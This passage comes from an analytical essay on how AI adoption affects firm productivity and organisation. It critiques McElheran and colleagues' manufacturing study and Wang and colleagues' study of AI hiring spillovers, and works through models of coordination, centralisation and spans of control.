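The calculation multiplies a modest gap between plants by about twelve, and it is right only if AI caused the whole gap. There is good reason to doubt that it did. Some managers who did not report a lack of expertise had AI engineers on site, but others had never considered AI and so had no reason to notice the lack. Managers who did report it may have looked into AI seriously, perhaps because they are ambitious and their plants are well run. In that case, plants whose managers did not report it would be less productive on average even if AI had no effect.

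McElheran and colleagues discuss the opposite worry, that a lack of AI expertise is a sign of general incompetence. They correctly point out that plants reporting this lack were more productive, whereas general incompetence would have made them less productive. But this does not answer the worry about ambitious managers.

The other check is more relevant. In job shops and single-plant firms, the instrument did not predict AI use. If the instrument reflected something else about plant quality, it should still have predicted productivity there. The productivity gaps were only about 2% and 1%, and neither was significant, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap as large as the 6% in the full sample.

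Even if the instrument is valid, the 44% applies to the plants, about 3% of the sample, that would use a lot of AI only if their managers saw no shortage of expertise, not to the average AI user. These plants were 60% less likely than the average plant to be highly digitalised, so they probably had less or worse data to train a model on. They were also 48% less likely to share a site with headquarters, which may have left them with less support. When the researchers instead used as their instrument a manager's statement that AI was already in wide use, they found no significant loss.

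The estimates of 1.3% and 1.9% are a better guide to the typical manufacturer. The 44% suggests at most that some poorly prepared plants lost a great deal. The evidence that AI physically disrupted production calls for the same caution, because it relies on the same instrument. For each standard deviation increase in AI use, the researchers estimate that a plant held $2.9 million more in half-finished goods, had about 50% more robots and employed 43% fewer people.

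The instrumental regression could also give a false contrast between AI and older technology, since it shows a large positive effect for predictive analytics (0.22). This effect arises almost entirely because plants that use predictive analytics also tend to use AI. The regression estimates a large loss from AI, so it has to estimate an equally large gain from predictive analytics to match these plants' actual output. In the ordinary comparison, predictive analytics had no significant association with productivity.

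### Older and younger firms

The average early loss combines very different results for firms of different ages. The researchers estimated how the effect of AI changes with the logarithm of a firm's age. For one standard deviation more AI, their formulas imply:

| Age of firm | Productivity change, 2012 to 2017 | Extra growth in labour productivity, 2017 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.0% gain | 1.1% |
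| 10 years | 0.8% gain | 0.8% |
| 25 years | 2.0% loss | 0.3% |
| 50 years | 4.0% loss | none |

McElheran and colleagues say that AI raised the later growth of younger businesses by roughly 2%, but their formula gives that figure for a one-year-old firm. The panel covers only firms that already existed in 2012, so even the youngest were about five years old by 2017.

Few firms in these figures follow a J-curve. The youngest had no dip, and the oldest had not begun to recover by 2021. A firm of average age lost 2.0% and then regained about a sixth of that over four years. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell when the net return becomes positive, and that the later gains are probably overstated because they exclude firms that closed before 2021. Across all ages, each standard deviation increase in AI was associated with 0.8% more employment growth and 0.5% more revenue growth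 from 2017 to 2021.

Brynjolfsson has since argued that the American economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the curve, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. His claim is about the whole economy and does not show that these manufacturers recovered.

Age could matter because workers at an old firm have spent years learning to get the most from its existing machines, and some of that knowledge is useless on a new system. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play" and that the changes it requires cause friction, particularly in established firms. But a young firm is not necessarily flat or decentralised. The researchers controlled for size, but they did not count management layers or measure who had the right to make decisions.

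Firms that put more emphasis on growth through new products and new markets also had smaller early losses. An emphasis on low costs or on quality for existing customers had no significant effect. Launching new products is related to experimentation, but a firm can launch many without testing any first.

### Indicators, targets and performance pay

The survey divided structured management practices into two groups. Process-focused practices include tracking performance indicators and setting production targets. People-focused practices include tying pay to targets, promoting people for performance instead of seniority, and quickly moving or dismissing poor performers. Plants with more process-focused practices used more AI, and plants with more people-focused practices used less. Plants with more union members also used more AI.

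These differences are small. A one-unit increase in the process index was associated with 0.04 standard deviations more AI use, and a one-unit increase in the people index with 0.03 less, compared with 0.39 for predictive analytics. A companion article, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict its AI use.

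The result for process-focused practices passes the adoption test for complements, which suggests that AI in factories went with more formal management of production. The people-focused result also casts some doubt on the idea that AI suits decentralised firms. Earlier research found that performance pay and decentralised decisions complement each other, so decentralised AI users should have had more performance pay. This evidence is only indirect, since the index also covers promotion and dismissal. The researchers did not run the corresponding performance test.

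### Lost practices at older plants

Older plants that used AI seem to have given up some of the practices that go with AI elsewhere. Using the same instrument, the researchers estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowered the structured management score by 0.83 standard deviations more in plants at least 25 years old than in younger ones. In particular, non-managers in the older plants reviewed performance indicators less often, and fewer workers knew the production targets.

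Such practices can give managers useful knowledge. McElheran and colleagues cite research on an American car factory where workers wrote problems on whiteboards. Managers collected the notes and changed the process for everyone who did the same job. If a plant replaces the whiteboard with software that monitors the machines, it may no longer learn about problems that workers notice but sensors don't detect.

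The researchers used an estimate from an experiment in Indian factories to calculate how much the lost practices lowered productivity. By that estimate, a fall of 0.83 standard deviations in such practices lowers productivity by 32%. The researchers estimate that AI lowered productivity at older plants by 68% in total, so they conclude that the lost practices explain roughly half of the decline.

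But percentage losses do not add up in this way. Suppose a plant's productivity starts at 100 and ends at 32. If the plant drops the practices first, productivity falls to 68, so the practices account for 32 of the 68 points lost. If everything else happens first, productivity falls to 47, and dropping the practices then takes it to 32, so they account for only 15 points, less than a quarter of the loss. With logarithms, the practices' share is about a third in either order. McElheran and colleagues used a third in an April 2025 version, with the same underlying estimates, and it is the better figure. It is still very uncertain, because both the fall in the score and the total loss have wide margins of error.

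### Incompatible routines or abandoned ones

The losses at older plants could mean AI is incompatible with their routines. Lean manufacturing responds to orders as they arrive and keeps stocks low so that problems show up quickly. A plant that relies on forecasts makes goods in advance and holds stock in case the forecast is wrong. Moving from lean manufacturing to forecasting could make the old reviews and targets less useful, and even a plant that kept them would lose productivity during the change.

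Alternatively, the routines may still have been useful, and the plants may have lost productivity by abandoning them. A manager might install machine vision and dismiss the inspectors, then find that nobody at the morning meeting can explain why a machine keeps jamming. Such a plant could have avoided part of the loss by keeping the meeting and the inspectors.

The estimate that dropped practices caused a third of the loss cannot be used to choose between these accounts, because it assumes the second one. It assumes the practices are as useful in factories with AI as they were in factories without it. If AI makes them less useful, dropping them does less harm, and something else must explain more of the loss.

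The adoption results favour the second account, at least for typical plants. Plants with more process-focused management used slightly more AI, when they should have used less if the two were incompatible. Continuous-flow plants, which are intensively managed and make few products, also had a smaller estimated loss, though the difference could be due to chance. But the instrumental estimates reflect unusual plants, and AI may have clashed with their routines even if it suited most others.

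Plants may also not have dropped the practices at all. The researchers appear to have compared practices and AI use across plants in 2021 rather than tracking each plant over time, and some older plants that used AI may never have had the practices. If the instrument is invalid, the apparent fall in practices could also have the same cause as the apparent loss of productivity.

### Other plants in the same firm

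A firm with several plants may gain from AI at one plant, even while that plant is struggling, by applying what it learns there at the others. McElheran and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more AI at a firm's other plants raised a plant's labour productivity by about 40%. They describe this as a gain for plants that did not use AI themselves. But the regression covers plants with and without AI and controls for each plant's own use, so it does not separately estimate the effect on plants without AI.

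The instrument is also weaker here. It is the number of the firm's other plants that reported no lack of AI expertise, and a firm with fifty plants will usually have more such plants than a firm with three. The listed controls include whether a plant belongs to a multi-plant firm, but not how many plants the firm has. Some of the 40% may therefore reflect the advantages of being part of a very large company.

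Even at face value, the gain from AI elsewhere in the firm was smaller than the loss from a plant's own AI, with coefficients of 0.34 and −0.82 in the same regression. A firm that increased AI equally at every plant would lose about 38% of its labour productivity in the short run. The gain would matter more once the early losses had passed, because a company could pay to develop a model in one plant and then copy it to the others. Copying would favour large firms with similar sites, as it did CVS with its pharmacies.

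## Theories of coordination and central control, 2021 to 2025

AI can fail to benefit a firm even when its predictions are right, because other parts of the firm have made plans that depend on the decisions it changes. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) modeled this problem in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, in response to Timothy Bresnahan's 2020 argument that AI would spread mainly in firms whose parts can change without disturbing one another.

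### Two departments and one forecast

Suppose one department of an online clothes shop recommends a coat to each customer, and another decides which coats to stock. Without AI, the first department recommends the best-selling coat to everyone. That coat suits 60% of customers, and it is always in stock because the second department knows what the first will recommend. With AI, the first department finds the right coat for every customer, but for 40% of them it is a coat the second department has not ordered.

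The damage depends on how tightly the two decisions are linked. A loosely linked shop earns money separately from each success. It earns $50 from recommending the right coat, since some customers will wait for it, and $30 from having the recommended coat in stock, since some will accept a second-best coat that arrives tomorrow. A shop that posts clothes to customers, who return anything they dislike, is tightly linked. It earns $100 if the coat is both right and in stock, and nothing otherwise.

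In the model, the return is

R = m(αA + γB) + (1 − m)βAB,

where A is 1 if the first decision is right and B is 1 if the second matches it (both are otherwise 0). The payoffs α, γ and β are here $50, $30 and $100, and m runs from 0 for a tightly linked firm to 1 for a loosely linked one. Let each message between the departments cost $5. They need one only when the AI picks something other than the best-seller, so messages cost $2 per customer on average.

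| | Loosely linked shop | Tightly linked shop |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.6 × 50 + 30 = $60 | 0.6 × 100 = $60 |
| AI without messages | 50 + 0.6 × 30 = $68 | 0.6 × 100 = $60 |
| AI with messages | 50 + 30 − 2 = $78 | 100 − 2 = $98 |

Without messages, AI adds $8 in the loosely linked shop and nothing in the tightly linked one. With AI, the tightly linked shop still satisfies only 60% of its customers, because it can't supply the right coat to the others. Before AI, it sent them the wrong one. With messages, AI adds more in the tightly linked shop ($38) than in the loosely linked one ($18).

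Even a loosely linked shop can lose money by using AI. If the right coat were worth $30 and having it in stock were worth $50, using AI without messages would cost the shop $8 per customer.

Agrawal and colleagues follow Bresnahan in treating Amazon's online store as loosely linked, so that Amazon could change its recommendations without changing much else. Their tightly linked example is Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes and sends them to its customers.

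In this model, communication is an organisational complement to AI. Without AI it has no value, because the first department always does the same thing and has nothing new to report. This suggests that AI differs from some earlier software, since it makes a department's decisions vary more, while a fixed reordering rule makes them more predictable. But the model does not include earlier IT, and a shared ERP system may be the cheapest way for the stock department to see what the AI has recommended. In that case, firms that standardised their systems for earlier IT would have an advantage with AI.

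The model gives no reason to prefer decentralised firms. "Loosely linked" describes how the firm earns money, not who has authority, and different people make the two decisions in every cell of the table. A single manager who made both decisions could also avoid the mismatch. The model also overstates the mismatch because it assumes that the stock department never has the right coat by luck, whereas a real warehouse with hundreds of coats would often have it.

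Firms also have rules and buffers that let people plan without good forecasts. In *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue that these rules and buffers can hold back the adoption of AI, and that the returns to AI rise when they become easier to change. If older factories had rules and buffers that were harder to change, this would help explain why they lost more from AI than younger ones.

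### Local knowledge at headquarters

A firm can let headquarters make all the decisions that depend on each other, instead of having departments send each other messages. The classic objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that nobody can plan an economy from the centre because the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it is hard to put into words. The same reasoning supports letting a shop manager choose what to stock.

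Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection because it can turn what local people know into data that headquarters can own and copy, and because it lets headquarters process far more of that data. For example, a shopkeeper might once have known best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts may now know better because they have detailed records from the tills. The argument is about "transformative" AI, which can do all the cognitive work that people can, so the results from factories in 2021 can't refute it.

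The model assumes that people put more effort into something they control. A café manager who controls the café can earn something from it even if talks with headquarters break down, and so has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If only the manager can hold that knowledge, local control is always better in the model. Headquarters gains nothing from controlling the café without that knowledge, and central control gives the manager less reason to learn.

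Once AI can transfer the knowledge, the answer depends on the gains from coordination. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let a be the share of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. In a chain of N similar cafés, where headquarters can process information from K of them, central control is better if

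λ > (N / K) × (1 + a(N + 1) / (N − 1)).

Suppose the chain has 100 cafés and a is 0.2. If headquarters can process information from 25 of them, central control is certain to be better when coordination multiplies the return on effort by more than 4.8. If headquarters can process information from 80, the threshold falls to 1.5. Central control can also be better below these thresholds.

Once a firm records local knowledge, local control is no longer guaranteed to be better than central control. Which is better then depends on how much the firm's sites gain from acting together. Cafés that share a supplier and a brand may gain a lot, while a holding company's bakery and shipyard may gain almost nothing.

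Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and they find early evidence largely consistent with this. Most of that evidence comes from earlier IT, such as the Mrs. Fields program and the satellite network that Walmart used from 1987 to show headquarters what each store was selling. They also point to American retail, where the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But a large retailer can still let its store managers decide, as Zara did. Labro, Lang and Omartian offer more direct evidence about decision rights, finding that plant managers had less authority in companies using predictive analytics.

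Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to strengthen a tendency towards central control that they already see in IT. Their theory therefore contradicts the claim that AI reverses what earlier IT required.

### Rare cases, withheld knowledge and changing conditions

Some knowledge may stay local because AI cannot learn it from data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people are better at reading a customer's face and at handling situations with few past examples. They expect this advantage to shrink as AI improves.

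Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, notes that headquarters has tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, headquarters often has the skill in marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out the local routines. If AI makes the skills at headquarters easy to copy, a restaurant owner can forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow outwards in this way, but think central control will still be attractive where decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb's reply is strongest for trades in which decisions are less interdependent.

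Goldfarb and his opponents also use "decentralisation" to mean both spreading economic activity over more firms and letting employees within a firm make more decisions. A franchisee who leaves a chain adds an independent business to the economy but may let the staff decide nothing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Sam Altman's prediction of billion-dollar companies with one employee as a sign of centralisation, and Goldfarb says it could equally mean radical decentralisation. Such companies would spread economic activity over more firms, but their existence would not show whether a firm with 500 employees should let its teams decide.

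Managers may also not want to hand over what they know. The model covers part of this problem, since managers who lose control put less effort into learning, but it does not cover managers who withhold what they already know. A café manager who has noticed that sales double on the evenings when a nearby choir rehearses might leave this out of the system, fearing that headquarters would take over the ordering. The till would still record the extra sales, and a good predictive model might find the pattern. It would be less likely to detect what customers asked for and could not get. Headquarters therefore depends most on managers' goodwill for knowledge that leaves no trace in the data, and may have to reward them for sharing it.

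Local decisions may also be better when conditions change quickly. A café manager can respond to a new competitor the same morning, whereas a model trained on past sales may need weeks to adjust. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig agree that local control may work better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty, and they do not expect steady centralisation. They also note that people cannot foresee every contingency, so someone on the spot may need authority to act. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as data travel faster and AI improves.

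Research cited in support found that a single AI agent often matched or outperformed several agents working together. This is weak evidence about firms, because the agents in a software system can usually all see the same information, whereas the case for local managers is that they know things headquarters does not.

### Errors, checks and the number of managers

Workers can also use AI to answer questions they would otherwise take to a manager. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, added this to Garicano's model, in which workers solve common problems and pass rare ones up to managers. The firm does not necessarily need fewer managers as a result, because it can respond by hiring workers who know less and therefore have more questions.

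In the model, problems range evenly from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). A worker solves those up to x, and AI attempts a share r of the rest, starting with the easiest. A share h of the AI's answers are wrong and worth nothing. Managers can solve everything, and each question takes t of a manager's time. If a solved problem is worth 1 and pay is w + ½kx², profit per worker is

1 − hr(1 − x) − (w + ½kx²) − (w + ½k)(1 − r)(1 − x)t.

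The terms after the 1 are the loss from AI errors, the worker's pay and the cost of managers' time. The firm chooses x to make profit as high as possible:

x = [(1 − r)(k + 2w)t + 2hr] / 2k.

Suppose each worker gets one problem an hour, worth $100 if solved. Pay runs from $20 an hour for someone who knows nothing to $60 for a manager, a question takes an hour of a manager's time, and the AI is wrong 20% of the time. (In the formulas, with $100 as the unit, w is 0.2, k is 0.8, t is 1 and h is 0.2.) The best arrangement is then:

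| Share of problems beyond the worker that AI attempts | Worker solves alone | AI attempts | Manager solves | Workers per manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0% | 25% | 4.0 |
| A quarter | 62.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% | 3.6 |
| Half | 50% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Three quarters | 37.5% | 46.9% | 15.6% | 6.4 |

At first, hiring cheaper workers saves the firm so much that it accepts more questions going to managers, and their span of control narrows. Later, the AI answers enough questions to reverse this, and the span widens. The span narrows at first only if workers already know a lot before the firm adopts AI (more than 62.5% of the problems, with these figures). If they know less, it widens from the start.

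More accurate AI can reduce the number of workers each manager supervises. If the AI attempts half of the problems that workers can't solve, cutting its error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the number of workers per manager from 4.0 to 3.6. The firm loses less to errors, so it hires workers who know less, and they bring more questions to their managers.

The results so far assume that nobody checks the AI's answers. If managers check them all and correct the mistakes, the effect depends on how long a check takes. If the AI attempts half of the problems the worker can't solve and gets 20% of them wrong, a six-minute check raises profit but cuts the number of workers per manager from 4.0 to 3.0. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time but each check takes 54 minutes, compulsory checking instead raises the number of workers per manager from 3.4 to 3.8, because the firm avoids checks by hiring workers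 who can solve 73% of problems themselves rather than 41%. The firm would earn more without such slow checks, so this case matters mainly where a law or a client requires them.

AI flattens the firm most clearly when it also makes workers faster. If nobody checks the answers and the AI again attempts half of the problems the worker can't solve, with a 20% error rate, doubling the number of problems each worker handles raises the number of workers per manager from 4.0 to 5.3. If each worker handles five times as many problems, the firm does best by hiring only people who can solve everything, and it needs no managers. This flat firm employs experts rather than novices who are given AI and more authority.

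A March 2026 revision of the model distinguishes AI that helps people from AI that does their work. If AI does the workers' tasks and the workers check the results, the firm needs workers who know more. If AI helps workers, helps senior experts or answers questions in the experts' place, the firm can hire workers who know less. In all four cases the span of control first narrows and then widens. Xu and colleagues think the model fits fields such as software, law and finance best, because people there can usually tell whether an answer is wrong.

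Firms cannot replace their workers as freely as the model assumes. If a firm keeps its experienced staff when it adopts AI, each manager may supervise more workers immediately, and fewer only years later as the firm hires less knowledgeable replacements. The model also has exactly two levels, except in the extreme case with no managers, so it predicts the number of workers per manager but not the number of management layers.

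### Predictions to test

These theories can all be true at once, because they concern different features of firms. Testing Agrawal and colleagues' theory would require measuring how closely departments' decisions depend on one another and how well they communicate. Better communication should raise the return to AI most in tightly linked firms. In the clothes shop example, it raises the gain from AI by $38 if the departments are tightly linked and by $10 if they are not. If better communication helped both kinds of firm equally, the theory would be wrong about what makes AI hard to adopt.

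Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory predicts that site managers will lose authority over pricing, stock and staffing after AI starts recording what they know. The loss should be largest where sites gain most from coordination. Growth in firm size would be weaker evidence for the theory, since earlier IT also favoured large firms. If Goldfarb is right that knowledge flows outwards, AI should instead lead more franchisees to leave their chains and succeed on their own.

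Xu and colleagues' theory predicts that as AI improves, the number of workers per manager will fall and then rise in firms whose workers already knew a good deal. It would count against the theory if the number rose from the start in these firms, even after they had replaced most of their staff. The theory also predicts that firms using AI to help workers will hire recruits who know less than those hired before.

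## The 2025 study that compared AI and IT spillovers

Wang and colleagues are the main source for the claim that AI suits flat firms that experiment. They found that American public companies were more productive when the AI workers they hired came from firms that scored high on flatness and lean startup practice. But the flatness score rises steeply with the size of the firm the workers left, and the study did not estimate whether flatness also matters for other IT workers.

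### Three pools of AI workers

The study uses about 460 million job records for 2010 to 2023, supplied by the data company Revelio Labs. Wang and colleagues searched the job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", "neural network" and "random forests". They excluded 135,550 records in which the matching letters meant something else, such as the French "j'ai" or "CV" for curriculum vitae. That left about 1.2 million AI workers, or 0.2% of the total. The search terms include "AI chatbot" but not "large language model", and most of the period came before generative AI spread, so the results are mainly about machine learning.

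The researchers matched these records to the accounts of 3,502 public companies. Of these, 2,189 had hired AI workers, from 15,964 different sources.

For each company and year, the AI pool is

A = Σ pᵢ × (AI workersᵢ / all workersᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of the company's AI recruits over the past five years who came from source i. The lean pool replaces the fraction with the share of the source's workers whose job descriptions contain lean startup terms. The flat pool replaces it with the source's flatness, defined as its number of employees divided by its number of levels. To count levels, the researchers sorted job titles into twelve types, including owner, vice president, director, manager and "other", and counted how many types each source had.

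Suppose a retailer hires ten AI workers, six from a large company and four from a start-up:

| | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50,000 | 60 |
| AI workers | 500 (1%) | 15 (25%) |
| Workers with lean terms | 100 (0.2%) | 3 (5%) |
| Levels | 12 | 4 |
| Flatness | 4,167 | 15 |

The retailer's AI pool is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 25% = 10.6%, and its lean pool is 2.1%. Its flat pool is 0.6 × 4,167 + 0.4 × 15 = 2,506, and nearly all of that comes from the large company.

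### What the regressions found

The pools then go into a production function like the one that Tambe and Hitt used for IT:

log S = β₁ log M + β₂ log K + β₃ log L + β₄ log H + β₅ log A + β₆ log F + β₇ log E + controls,

where S is the hiring company's sales, M its materials, K its capital, L its other workers and H its own AI workers. A, F and E are the AI, flat and lean pools. The controls are the year, the industry, and spending on advertising and research.

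Wang and colleagues estimated four versions. Asterisks mark coefficients that are significant at the 5% level:

| Pools included | AI pool | Lean pool | Flat pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.005* | – | – |
| AI and lean | 0.002 | 0.004* | – |
| AI and flat | −0.002 | – | 0.007* |
| All three | −0.002 | 0.000 | 0.007* |

They infer from the second and third rows that AI spillovers come mainly from flat or lean firms, and that hiring from firms that are neither brings little spillover. They take the last row as a sign that flatness matters more than lean practice.

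The regressions do not quite test whether AI knowledge spreads better from flat firms, because the flat pool contains no information about how much AI the source firms used. Taken literally, the third row means that a source's AI share makes no difference once its flatness is known, which is an odd result for a study of AI spillovers. A closer test would split the AI pool into flat sources and the rest, and compare the coefficients.

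The three pools are also hard to tell apart. In 42,277 of the 49,028 observations (86%), the company had no AI pool. A company with no AI recruits has zero on all three measures, so each measure partly reflects whether the company had recently hired any AI workers.

Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half the smallest positive value to every pool. If that smallest value were 0.001%, a company with no pool would count as having 0.0005%. The first row's coefficient would then imply that a company with a pool of 2.4% has about 4% higher sales than a company with none. Much of the estimate could therefore come from the difference between companies that recruit AI workers and companies that don't, and the two groups probably differ in many other ways.

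When Tambe and Hitt removed lasting differences between companies, their estimate for IT fell by four-fifths. Wang and colleagues controlled only for industry, because a company's sources change little from year to year. That is a real difficulty, but their estimate still includes the effects of those differences. If their AI coefficient also fell by four-fifths, it would be 0.001.

The small year-to-year changes also affect the standard errors. The coefficient on flatness is 3.5 standard errors from zero, but the researchers do not mention adjusting for the similarity of a company's observations across years, an adjustment that Tambe and Hitt made. Each company appears 14 times. If nothing about a company changed over that period, the correct standard errors would be about 3.7 times as large (the square root of 14), and the result for flatness would not be significant. The true correction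 is probably smaller.

The dataset has exactly 14 observations for every company, although many companies go public, merge or close within 14 years. The researchers filled in missing observations with industry averages but do not report how many they filled in.

### How large AI spillovers are

Wang and colleagues report that AI spillovers are two to three times as large as IT spillovers "after accounting for labor scale". They divide the 0.5% contribution of the AI pool by AI workers' 0.2% share of the workforce, which gives 2.5. Earlier research put the contribution of IT spillovers at 2% to 3% and IT workers at about 2% of the workforce, which gives 1 to 1.5. By these figures, AI spillovers are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as IT spillovers, slightly less than they state.

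This ratio mixes two measures, because Tambe and Hitt estimated the effect on value added, whereas the 0.5% is an effect on sales. Materials make up 63% of sales in the average company in the AI study, so 0.5% more sales from the same materials means about 1.4% more value added. The other source that Wang and colleagues cite for the range is *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?*. Jin presented an earlier version of that research in *Essays on Social Media, Hiring Networks and Firm Performance* (2016), and estimated that sales were 1.5% to 1.8% higher for each standard deviation increase in the IT pool, which differs from both of the other measures. The effect was no longer significant when estimated with instrumental variables.

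The AI share is uncertain too. The average company in the study had 16 identified AI workers and about 21,200 others, a share of 0.08%, not 0.2%. Using 0.08% would more than double the ratio.

Wang and colleagues ran a regression that included both the AI pool and a pool of other IT workers, which allows a better comparison. The coefficient was 0.002 for AI and 0.005 for other IT, so doubling the AI pool was associated with 0.14% more sales and doubling the IT pool with 0.35% more. AI spillovers look larger only when divided by the number of AI workers, which is small. The AI coefficient was also 60% lower than its original 0.005, a drop the researchers call a slight shrinkage.

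Errors in counting a company's own AI workers could inflate the spillover estimate. Tambe and Hitt's *Measuring Information Technology Spillovers* shows that such errors can bias IT spillover estimates significantly upwards. Suppose a company has 40 AI workers but only 16 have job descriptions that match the search terms. If companies that recruit from AI-intensive firms tend to have more of these uncounted workers, the regression will count some of what those workers produce as spillovers.

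None of this affects which kind of firm suits AI, because a technology could have large spillovers from every kind of source.

### Flatness or size

Dividing employees by levels is reasonable for comparing firms of the same size. If the large company in the example cut its levels from 12 to 6, its score would double to 8,333. But the measure works poorly for firms of different sizes, because the number of levels can change a score by at most a factor of 12, while the large company has 833 times as many employees as the start-up. Even if the start-up had only one level, its score would rise only to 60. A company with a million employees scores at least 83,000 regardless of its number of levels.

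If the retailer had hired all ten AI workers from the start-up, its flat pool would have fallen from 2,506 to 15, and the estimates in the third row of the regression table imply that its sales would have been about 4% lower. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to recruit from flat, experimental firms.

The result may therefore mean that AI workers from large firms are more valuable. Large firms may give them more data to learn from, pay enough to attract better people, or select people more carefully. In that case AI spillovers would come from large firms, as Wang and colleagues believe earlier IT spillovers did.

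The researchers could have checked this by controlling for the size of the source firms, but every size control in the paper's regressions describes the hiring company. They did check whether the number of levels varied between departments of the same firm and found little difference, but that is a separate problem. A simple remedy would be to include the source firms' number of employees and number of levels as two variables instead of one ratio. If flatness is what matters, then among companies whose source firms are equally large, those whose source firms have fewer levels should be more productive.

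It is also unclear whether the regressions used the ratio. The paper's summary statistics give the flat pool an average of 1.05 and a maximum of 12. If the flat pool is zero for the 86% of observations without an AI pool, the average for the rest is about 7.6. These numbers look like a count of levels, which runs from 1 to 12. If the researchers used that count by mistake, the positive coefficient would mean that AI workers from firms with more levels brought larger gains, the reverse of the paper's conclusion. The table may instead report logarithms (the logarithm of 4,167 is 8.3), or the 12 may be a misprint. The same table gives identical maximums for advertising spending and the number of non-AI workers, so it probably contains at least one error.

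Firm size is a problem even if the measure is a simple count, because firms usually add levels as they grow. Wang and colleagues took their counting method from Lee's *The myth of the flat start-up* (2022). According to Knowledge at Wharton, Lee found that the most successful businesses that begin flat usually start adding levels of management at about 20 or 30 employees. Lee also distinguishes creative success from commercial success, which is closer to productivity, and suggests that a flatter hierarchy can improve creative success.

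The number of job title types can also differ from the number of management layers. The chain of eighty coffee shops described earlier has four layers: an owner, regional managers, shop managers and staff. This method would count only three, because both kinds of manager have "manager" in their titles. It would also count a junior "product owner" at a software firm as an owner, the highest level, because "owner" is one of the listed terms.

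The lean measure is a share of the workforce, so it does not have the same problem with size. But it relies on much the same broad search terms as Wang and Wu's study of Chinese startups, including "lab (technician)". The network of job moves includes universities, which employ many lab technicians and have few people with titles like "vice president". An AI researcher hired straight from a large university could therefore appear to come from a flat and lean firm.

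### Job breadth, pay and innovation

Wang and colleagues think flat, lean firms produce AI generalists, who have worked with many parts of a business and can adapt what they know to a new company. They looked for signs of this in the recruits' jobs and pay, and in how fast the hiring companies innovated.

The study measured the breadth of a job by counting the parts of its title separated by commas, ampersands, slashes, dashes or vertical bars. "Data scientist" counts as one role, and "Director, Sales & Marketing" as three. Recruits from flat and lean sources had broader jobs by this measure. When the regression included both pools, only the flat pool had a positive coefficient.

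This regression explains 94% of the variation in job breadth, which is suspiciously high. The likely reason is again the companies without AI recruits. These companies have no recruits' job titles to count, yet the regression includes all 49,027 observations, so the researchers must have assigned them a value. If they assigned all these companies the same low value, the regression would fit well simply because companies with AI recruits have both a flat pool and job titles, while the others have neither.

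Recruits from flat and lean sources also received larger pay rises when they moved, which fits the idea that they were worth more to their new employers. But companies may pay more for recruits from famous firms, and many famous firms are large. With both pools included, the result for lean practice remained significant at the 1% level, while the result for flatness was significant only at the 10% level.

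To measure innovation time, the researchers divided 365 by the number of trademarks a company applied for, or patents it received, in a year. A company with 5 patents gets a time of 73 days, and one with 50 gets 7.3 days, even if every patent took three years. The measure therefore captures how much a company patents, not how quickly it turns an idea into a patent. Both pools were associated with shorter times when the researchers tested them in separate models. When they put both in the same model, only the lean pool remained statistically significant for patents, and neither pool was significant for trademarks.

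Flatness matters more than lean practice for sales and job breadth, but less for pay and patents. The two may help in different ways. More simply, the two pools may overlap so much that small differences between outcomes determine which one appears significant.

### Two instruments

Productive companies may find it easier to recruit from the best AI employers, so Wang and colleagues used two instruments. The first is based on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. American states differ in how strictly they enforce these agreements, and California bans them. For each company, the researchers averaged the strictness of enforcement across the states its AI recruits came from. The second instrument is the average AI pool of the company's source firms, which is high if those firms themselves hire from AI-intensive firms.

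With the first instrument, the coefficient was 0.011 for the lean pool and 0.007 for the flat pool. With the second, it was 0.017 for the lean pool and 0.077 for the flat pool. All four coefficients are significant at the 5% level, and the researchers rely only on their signs.

In the regression that gives 0.077 for flatness, however, the coefficient on the AI pool is −0.076, also significant. The negative coefficient more likely arises because the two pools move together too closely for the regression to separate them than because doubling the AI share at a company's sources lowers its sales by 5%. The two coefficients sum to 0.001, and when the sum is this close to zero, a large positive coefficient on one pool requires a large negative one on the other.

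A company chooses which states to recruit from, even if state laws are outside its control. One that hires in California may also gain from the state's suppliers, investors and other skilled workers. When the researchers repeated the analysis excluding the hiring companies based in California, the result for flatness held up, but the simple estimate for lean practice fell to 0.003 and was no longer significant. The same problem remains for companies elsewhere that recruit from California, which this check still includes.

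Wang and colleagues also tested their instruments on companies that had not hired AI workers. If the instruments affect sales only through AI recruits, they should not predict sales in these companies. The researchers found no significant relationship, but their estimates are imprecise. For the second instrument, the coefficient was 0.277 in companies without an AI pool and 0.039 in companies with one. The larger coefficient is not significant only because its standard error is 0.213, so the test cannot rule out an effect much larger than the one in companies with AI recruits.

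It is also unclear what this test measures. Both instruments are averages over the places a company's AI recruits came from, but these companies had no AI recruits. Industry averages may have replaced the missing values, in which case the test provides little evidence about the instruments.

### The missing comparison with IT

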